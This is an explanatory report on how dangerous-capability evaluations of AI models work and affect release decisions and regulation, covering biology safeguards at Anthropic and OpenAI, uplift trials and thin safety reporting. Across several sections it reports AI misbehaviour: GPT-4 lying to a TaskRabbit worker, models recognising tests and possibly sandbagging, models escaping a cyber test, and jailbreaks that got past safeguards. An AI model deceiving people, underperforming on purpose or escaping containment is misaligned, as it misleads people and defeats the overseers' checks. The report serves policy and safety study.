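# How dangerous-capability evaluations affect the deployment and regulation of AI

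## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and the effects they can have

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside research groups and government bodies also run them. If a test shows that a model has such a capability, the developer may hold the model back or add safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do. Safeguards include filters on the model's answers, limits on who may use it, and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

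Testing is usually justified by its effect on those decisions. A test is worth running if it keeps a dangerous model away from someone who would have caused a catastrophe with it. But competitors, investors and legislators also read the results, which may over time affect which companies build AI and what rules they work under. So a test can make a catastrophe a little less likely, and it can also change what sort of world people live in if no catastrophe happens. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how people use test results to make decisions.

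### From a test to a release decision

The process starts with a threat model, a description of how someone could use an AI model to cause a particular harm, or how the model could cause it without being instructed to. Google DeepMind initially covered seven threat models. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on the company's approach, Phuong (2024) said these included autonomous action, cyberattacks, faster AI research and two biological threats, one where the model helps amateurs and one where it helps experts.

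The split between amateurs and experts matters because the same model helps them by different amounts. Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to someone who has no uranium. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had.

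Evaluators cannot have a model attack a real power grid, so they write a proxy, a safer task that requires the same skills. For hacking, DeepMind uses Capture the Flag challenges, puzzles with planted security flaws that people originally wrote for entertainment and training. A proxy can differ greatly from the harm it stands for. The CSIS guide describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for producing live virus. The odds of producing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who had a frontier model as for people who had only the internet. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A developer that tested only protocol writing would have been more alarmed than one that also tested laboratory work.

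Evaluators next draw out the model's full ability, a step they call elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, give the model tools, or fine-tune it (train it further on relevant tasks). Phuong reported that a few weeks of this work raised DeepMind's scores by about 30%.

The resulting score means little until someone compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards. DeepMind wants its tests to trigger some time before a model reaches the level the company considers critical, so that there is time to prepare. Developers mostly set the thresholds themselves. The governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit wanted shared thresholds, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has published a generally accepted set.

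When a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, the developer chooses safeguards and then decides whether and how to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes using test results in decisions about training and security as well. Under this proposal, a worrying result partway through a training run would be grounds to pause the run, and a model with dangerous abilities would need strong protection against theft.

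*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind inferring from a low score that a model is safe to release. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant threat and elicited enough of the model's ability. A model that fails the proxy task must also be unable to do the real one by any route. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend their assumptions, and that development stop where the defence is inadequate.

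### Who runs the tests, and what else they test for

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to behave harmfully or against instructions, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests what it is able to do. An obedient model can still help a malicious user build a weapon, and a disobedient one may be too weak to hurt anybody. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, good behaviour in testing does not cancel a bad capability result, and the developer still needs both strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of alignment.

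Developers' own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, and Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could substitute for the developers' tests. But these staff work for a company that wants to sell the model, so there is also interest in testing by outside researchers, independent auditors who judge whether release is safe, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outsiders often have less knowledge of the model and less access to it, which can affect their results, as the best-known early example shows.

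Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave the model tasks such as phishing a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one task, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

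ARC found the early versions of GPT-4 that it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 system card*, the report published with the model, adds that ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and had no access to the final version, which improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones. A reliable judgement about the model at launch would require ARC to have both the final version and the ability to fine-tune it. OpenAI launched the model anyway, so ARC's test is a poor example of a result that cleared a model for release.

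Shevlane and 20 co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes, published their blueprint two months later. Developers then began to publish safety frameworks, policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appeared in 2023. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to May 2024. That same month sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to evaluate their models for severe risks; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted only those three as having already released detailed policies. (METR is an evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team.)

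The practice spread quickly after that. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce. Most of the commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on protecting model weights.

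### What a result can establish

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities and never an upper bound, because evaluators have no method for checking whether they have found the best way to use the model.

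Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A gain this large is probably near the extreme, and the 30% gain that Phuong reported may be more typical, but an evaluator who sees a score of 5% cannot tell which case applies.

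*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour evaluators find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the danger.

A low score can still be informative, and Barnett and Thiergart do not claim otherwise. When the concern is misuse, evaluators need only draw out more of the model's abilities than attackers would, even if they don't find its true limit. This is feasible in principle if the public gets only monitored access while evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and they may never have had it over a well-resourced state. When the concern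 is a model that acts on its own, the comparison with attackers doesn't apply, and the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit.

When tests neither find a dangerous ability nor rule one out, a developer can release the model without further safeguards or add them as a precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards in 2025, after they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

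Another difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, showed twelve models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked a few closed questions about where each came from. The study's measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

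A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it appears to be under observation. How often either happens is much less clear. Li and colleagues asked their models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise tests, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

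A model's recognition that it is being tested does the most damage to alignment evaluations, which are meant to show how the model behaves when nobody is checking. A high score on a capability test remains fairly reliable, because a model cannot pretend to exploit a flaw that it is unable to exploit, though it can cheat, for example by finding the answer key. For capability tests, recognition is mainly another reason to distrust a low score, since the model may be hiding what it can do. Fine-tuning on the task can reveal some hidden abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where humans have examples to train on.

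### Side effects of testing

Testing can also cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues named four hazards and gave the most space to **spreading dangerous capabilities**. A published result may persuade a government or a criminal group that an attack is worth investing in; they repeat the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Test questions can also serve as training data for anyone who wants a model that answers them well. Methods that help evaluators elicit a model's capabilities also help attackers do so. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a dangerous model to study it, and Shevlane and colleagues compare the more inventive cases to gain-of-function research on viruses.

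**Competitive pressure** arises when developers see one another's results. A company that learns what a rival is about to release may rush out its own model and cut safety work short. Dangerous abilities tend to accompany general ability, so rivals can also infer from an alarming result that they have fallen behind. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when they cross thresholds set high enough to reveal little.

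A developer can also produce superficial improvements in safety by training its model to pass the tests, either deliberately or because the questions leaked into the training data. The paper compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Private test sets help prevent it, but a milder version is harder to avoid. If developers discard every model that fails, they may over the years favour training methods that produce models that only look safe.

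The last hazard is **harm during testing**. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker is a small example. Shevlane and colleagues thought that, in an extreme case, a badly run test of a model's ability to spread itself might allow it to do so. That seemed a remote possibility in 2023, but less so after July 2026, when, according to CSIS, OpenAI models escaped a cyber test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

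The paper's list of hazards omits overtrust, where people release a risky model because they put too much faith in evaluation results. The paper treats this as a limitation of evaluations instead. The list also covers publicity only in part. Rivals can learn from a frightening result that a model is strong, but so can customers and investors, which the developer may welcome.

The hazards also don't include any advantage to incumbents, the developers large enough to absorb costs that would burden a smaller or newer company. This omission is slightly odd, because the paper recommends mandatory external audits for highly capable models and suggests that rules could set a minimum testing period before release. Both take time and money, and a three-month delay would hurt a company with one product and a year's funding more than it would hurt Google. Perhaps the authors expected the burden to fall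 only on companies at the frontier, which are rich enough to bear it.

The choice of regulatory regime is also missing. Once good tests exist, legislators can easily write a law that attaches duties to test results, and they may pass it instead of, for example, a law on liability or one that limits computing power. Whether that is the better choice depends on the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in general terms that policymakers who act too early can entrench interventions that do not work.

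### Survival effects and trajectory effects

These consequences are hard to compare because they affect different things. A survival effect is a change in the probability of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value. Suppose a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus capable of ending civilisation, and the developer blocks those answers before release. The test has had a positive survival effect if there was even a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would otherwise have used them.

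A trajectory effect is a lasting change in how good the future is if that catastrophe is avoided. Suppose a legislature requires tests so expensive that only three companies can afford them, and those three go on to control the most powerful technology in the world for centuries, on terms that suit their owners. The future would be worse than it might have been, even though nobody had died. Trajectory effects can also be good, for instance if early testing builds competent public institutions that last. The two kinds of effect roughly multiply, because the quality of the future matters only if the catastrophe is avoided.

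Both definitions compare the world with what it would have been without the evaluation. If the developer in the first example had planned to block the answers anyway, its test had no survival effect through that decision, however alarming the score. A trajectory effect must also be lasting. If a legislature repeals a testing law after four years and the industry is left much as it was, the law had no trajectory effect, even if it bankrupted a few start-ups.

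## Biology tests that switched on safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Two months later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code for its user. Both companies had tested whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither had established that its model crossed the relevant capability threshold, but they could no longer be confident that it didn't, so they added safeguards rather than withhold the models.

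### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against more persistent misuse and against theft of the model's weights by skilled criminals. A model needs ASL-3 protections once it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that ASL-3 also applies to any model that the company has not shown to be sufficiently far below this threshold.

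The test closest to this threshold was a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time) and 63% for people with Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift, the score with the model divided by the score without it, was about 2.5. Anthropic considered uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and thought 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

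Opus 4's result was therefore within the acceptable range, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been above 2.8 with the same plans from the Opus 4 group. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, even though every participant had made critical errors.

The other tests did not settle the matter:

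| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | 2.8 or less is acceptable, 5 or more adds significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
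| Designing viral DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not achieved | Not achieved |

Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one virology task but fell well short of the threshold on weapons knowledge, where it did slightly worse than the previous model. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers. A test of virology questions with images was no longer informative because even the previous Claude model beat the experts' average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* likewise finds that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind.

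Anthropic had already decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model, whether or not it had shown them to be necessary, although someone could have argued from these numbers for keeping Opus 4 under ASL-2. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) dates the decision to the period after the launch of the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was well below the threshold but had improved on weapons-related proxy tasks. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start finding their faults. It also pointed out that a model near a threshold takes longer to classify, so a company that waits for a firm answer may have to delay a launch or release a model it doesn't understand.

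The tests of Opus 4 therefore had less effect than they seem to. Anthropic would probably have launched the model under ASL-3 even if the scores had been low, and removed the safeguards later, an option it kept open. The earlier tests, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, probably mattered more because they started the preparation. The 2025 results did decide the treatment of Sonnet 4, which was released under ASL-2. That decision still took some judgement, because both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation.

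### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold, called "High", for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but, as a precaution, treated the launch as High. The agent was the first OpenAI product in that class, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025).

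OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that each new one was slightly better. A company that checks only whether the latest improvement is large can cross a threshold through a series of small improvements without concluding that it has done so.

The agent was only a small step beyond earlier models. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than older models, which had all beaten the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but still scored below the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists. It improved most clearly at searching the scientific literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very difficult questions that depend on finding the right papers. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

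Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each using a version of the agent without safeguards. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected that novices would still lack practical skill and judgement, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI also tested novices, including contractors from scientific fields other than biology. Participants took two one-hour quizzes on producing abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax, one with ordinary internet resources and one with the agent. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

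The two trials measured different things, so OpenAI's results are less reassuring than they look beside Anthropic's. Anthropic removed the safeguards to find out what the model could contribute. OpenAI used a pre-release version of the product to find out whether novices could get dangerous help from it in practice. A flat score in OpenAI's trial could mean that the model had little to offer or that the safeguards blocked its help. OpenAI also designed the study to detect only a large effect. The quizzes are decent evidence that the product gave novices no large advantage on such questions, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the underlying model crossed the High threshold.

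OpenAI, like Anthropic, would probably have taken the precaution soon anyway. It had been working on biological safeguards for more than a year. It released GPT-5 three weeks after the agent, and the *GPT-5* system card repeats the precautionary reasoning almost word for word.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommended OpenAI's decision as an example to other developers. But the commentary *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls its framework requires at this level. Fortune reported that the new product might help build a biological weapon, and this coverage may have reached people who would misuse it.

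### What the safeguards do and what they cost

Both companies added automated filters to their models. Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic wrote descriptions of permitted and prohibited uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, then a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the answer.

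The companies also watch for suspicious use, pay outside researchers who find ways past the filters, and protect their models' weights from theft. Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it hard to steal a file as large as the weights without setting off an alarm.

Both companies worry mainly about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past all the defences, and neither tries to stop every dangerous sentence. Someone making a weapon would need help with many steps over weeks or months, so a single answer that got through would be of little use. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and ban the user.

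OpenAI reported that the agent's own training produced safe answers to 88% of prompts that experts with relevant PhDs had written to trick the model, compared with 78% for o4-mini, an earlier model. Its fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and its reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test set. If the model's training and the monitor failed independently, about 2% of difficult attacks would get past both. The true figure is probably higher, because a prompt that fools one language model is fairly likely to fool another.

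Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that got past the safeguards on early versions of the product, with the help of internal information from OpenAI. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research group, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, although it thought the agent was more resistant than other models it had tested comparably. The testing improved the safeguards, but it also suggests that a skilled and patient attacker could have found similar attacks, and nobody knows how many remain.

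Much less is known about the safeguards' drawbacks. In the difficult test set, 35% of the items OpenAI's monitor flagged were harmless. That figure can't be applied to ordinary use, where most questions are easier to judge but dangerous ones are so rare that even a small error rate could make most alarms false. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer real threats. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said that the filters required "moderate" extra computing and that it expected wrongly blocked requests to affect a narrow range of traffic, but it gave no number for either.

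This burden falls mostly on biologists with legitimate questions. Both companies planned exemptions for vetted users. Anthropic offers them to organisations it has an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of compliance. A large drug company can meet those conditions more easily than a graduate student. If AI becomes as important to biology as the companies expect, the exemptions would give established institutions a modest advantage.

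### How the safeguards carried over to later models

The safeguards began as a precaution for each company's most capable system and later became routine. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and began to describe biological and chemical risk with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1, which is close to the old ASL-3 threshold, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take much rarer expertise to make.

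Anthropic's judgements about CB-1 became firmer. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the company concluded that this model had likely crossed the threshold. By October 2026, it was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as meeting CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026). It gave Haiku the corresponding filters after automated tests alone, without the trials with human participants that it had run for Opus 4. It had also put those filters on Claude Sonnet 5, although it considered that model to be of limited help to people who lacked the ability to develop such weapons. Once the filters existed, the company seems to have needed less evidence to use them.

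CB-2 has been harder to judge. *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card that also covers Mythos 5, places the models below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier ones. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold changed from helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing to standing in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher threshold.

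Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, follows the same pattern. Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities and judges that it does not reach CB-2. But it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than its other recent models, and these also limit access to biology research capabilities that could be used for good or harm. In 2025 the filters were meant to block a narrow class of content. The safeguards presumably hinder legitimate research more now than they did then, although the model can also do more damage.

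### How much risk the safeguards removed

The amount of risk that a safeguard removes depends on several things, which roughly multiply:

*risk removed = number of attempts × chance of success without the model × (uplift − 1) × share of users whom the safeguards stop × share of those users who have no equally good alternative*

Nobody has good numbers for most of these terms. Researchers have most directly measured uplift, which here means the factor by which the model raises an attacker's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it in the laboratory trial with 153 participants.

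The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and a list of supplies that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks, in order, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that served as a safe stand-in for a dangerous one. The models included Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers off, so the trial comes close to measuring the help that the ASL-3 safeguards were meant to block.

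Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). These are too few successes to show much about whether the models helped or hindered. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results were more favourable to the models. Participants with AI access got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI access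 made success less likely, to 2.62.

A real weapons project has many more steps, but the trial offers little evidence that gains multiply from step to step. The same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, no higher than for a single task, perhaps because the same capable people tended to succeed at all of them. If gains did multiply, a 1.4-fold gain at each of ten independent steps would produce a nearly thirty-fold gain overall.

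Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a non-significant difference is not evidence of safety. Because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also want anyone who claims safety to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. The trial did not meet that standard, but the pooled interval stops well below a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices only a little help in the laboratory. If so, the safeguards on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent did little to reduce the risk from novices in their first few months.

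That conclusion does not carry over to 2026 models. Some of the participants' problems in 2025 came from the models, which often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Better models can fix this. Other problems came from how participants used the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. People may get better at this. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that learning laboratory work depends partly on watching someone do it, so progress in AI may matter less there. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

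A small change in uplift also makes a large difference to how much risk a safeguard removes. If uplift rises from 1.4 to 5, the extra risk from the model rises from 0.4 to 4 times the unaided chance of success, so a filter that stops the same share of attackers removes ten times as much risk. This supports Anthropic's decision to start early. The filter did little in 2025, but running it gave the company a year of practice before it had models it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

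The trial also tested only beginners, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps experts. OpenAI's threat model includes experts who use AI to modify and deploy known biological threats, and the company's outside testers thought that people with laboratory experience would gain most from the agent.

The 2025 thresholds and CB-1 mainly concern known weapons. A successful attack with these could kill a great many people, but it would usually fall far short of ending civilisation or destroying nearly all future value. The safeguards therefore do much less to improve civilisation's chance of survival than to reduce expected deaths. New pathogens, which CB-2 covers, could more plausibly end civilisation, but Anthropic judges that its models have not yet reached the CB-2 threshold.

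The last term in the product may be the weakest. An attacker can choose any available model, so strong filters on one model help only if the alternatives are less capable or also have filters. OpenAI added safeguards within two months of Anthropic, which removed one unfiltered alternative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had published a trial of this kind. A company can have safeguards without publishing a trial, but outsiders then have less evidence to judge them by.

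Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more serious problem. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters work because every request passes through the company's systems. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filter and train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't ban that user or patch the copy.

The way companies measure uplift can obscure how little a filter adds once free models are capable. Anthropic says its trials compare the model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet, and for ASL-3 it measured success against the tools of 2023. Those baselines are sensible for judging whether AI in general has made weapons easier to build, but poor for judging what a filter on Claude achieves in late 2026, when attackers can turn to free models much better than anything from 2023. A new model can remain far above the threshold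 on that measure even though its filter protects people only from the abilities that free models lack.

One company's safeguards therefore keep a capability from attackers only until an unprotected model, such as one with open weights, can match it. The delay still has value if governments and companies use it to improve vaccines, disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders.

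## Evaluation reports used to reassure

OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent because its tests could not show that the agent was safe. Three months earlier, in April 2025, it had released another model, o3, after running similar tests and judging that o3 did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI's report on o3 gives readers almost no way to check that judgement.

Critics call this kind of reporting safety-washing, which means presenting work or results as evidence of safety when they are not. A company can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. It may correctly believe that its model is safe but publish a report that gives outsiders little reason to agree.

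### What OpenAI did not explain about o3

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini covers four biology tests:

| Test | Human comparison | o3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of making a biological threat | None reported | Above 20% at every stage, for a version trained not to refuse |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | Human average of 40% | Above the average |
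| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | PhD scientists' median of 42%, consensus score of 54% | Below the consensus; only a version that browsed the web and did not refuse beat the median |
| Tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing the work | 80th-percentile PhD expert at 63%, consensus score of 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

o3 did better than most individual specialists on tacit knowledge, but it scored below the experts' consensus on both tests that included one. However, the High threshold concerns whether a model can meaningfully help novices, and a model can do that without outperforming a panel of scientists, since even a mediocre virologist available all day would help a novice much more than a search engine would.

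OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of giving novices this help, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It did not say which test results would put a model over the threshold. Perhaps o3 would have needed to beat the consensus on every test, or perhaps on only one. This left the burden of proof on anyone who doubted OpenAI's conclusion.

OpenAI also did not explain how much weight it gave each test, which matters because the results differed. The least impressive result for o3 was on the protocol questions, a harder version of part of LAB-Bench, which is a broad benchmark for biology research. The virology questions came from SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Epoch AI considers a virology test by SecureBio substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench.

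The later decision on ChatGPT agent makes the judgement look even less dependent on scores. OpenAI treated the agent as High, although its biology results were only slightly better overall than those of earlier models. One plausible explanation is that the safeguards were ready by July. OpenAI had written in April that it was investing more in them.

OpenAI was probably still right about o3, because the models of the time helped novices little in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. OpenAI would almost certainly have released o3 anyway, so a stricter judgement would have brought the safeguards forward by three months at most. The greater worry is that OpenAI could have written much the same report about a dangerous model.

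OpenAI's argument about cyberattacks was better. It built two simulated computer networks and asked the models to break into them. Neither o3 nor o4-mini succeeded unaided or with hints, though both did well when given part of the solution as code. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges and would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Readers can tell from these tests roughly what result would have been worrying. But OpenAI also wrote that the models had not done "sufficiently" well on professional-level hacking puzzles, without defining a sufficient score. Given 12 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 59% of them.

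### Other thin, late and missing reports

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an earlier critique of the report on the o1-preview model, raises the same problem. It points out that the final model scored 81% on one test, while human experts with access to Google scored about 79%, a figure OpenAI had not included.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons-related capabilities because the model did not consistently help with the most difficult stages. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave more numbers for Claude Opus 4, including the thresholds for its planning trial, but for the tests on three simulated networks it reported only that the model generally did better than its predecessor, which had already passed two of the three.

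Outsiders also need to know how hard a company tried to draw out a model's abilities. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. On another set of research tasks, a Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, although Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. A reader who sees only the lower score in either case could badly underestimate the model.

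*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks several reports against STREAM, a reporting standard with 23 criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to o3's protocol test, and 8 of 22 for the long questions. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. But for 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company complied at least partly on some test. Most of the omitted information was therefore of a kind that a competitor, or the same company on another test, had published at least in part.

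Some developers published even less. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats, but did not share the results. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), which compares how companies elicit their models' abilities, lists several companies as having reported no tests.

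Other reports came out after the product was released. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, at the start of February 2025, but its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25. OpenAI wrote that it had done its safety testing before launch, so the delay need not have affected its own decision to launch. However, outsiders had no report to criticise for the first few weeks that the tool was in use.

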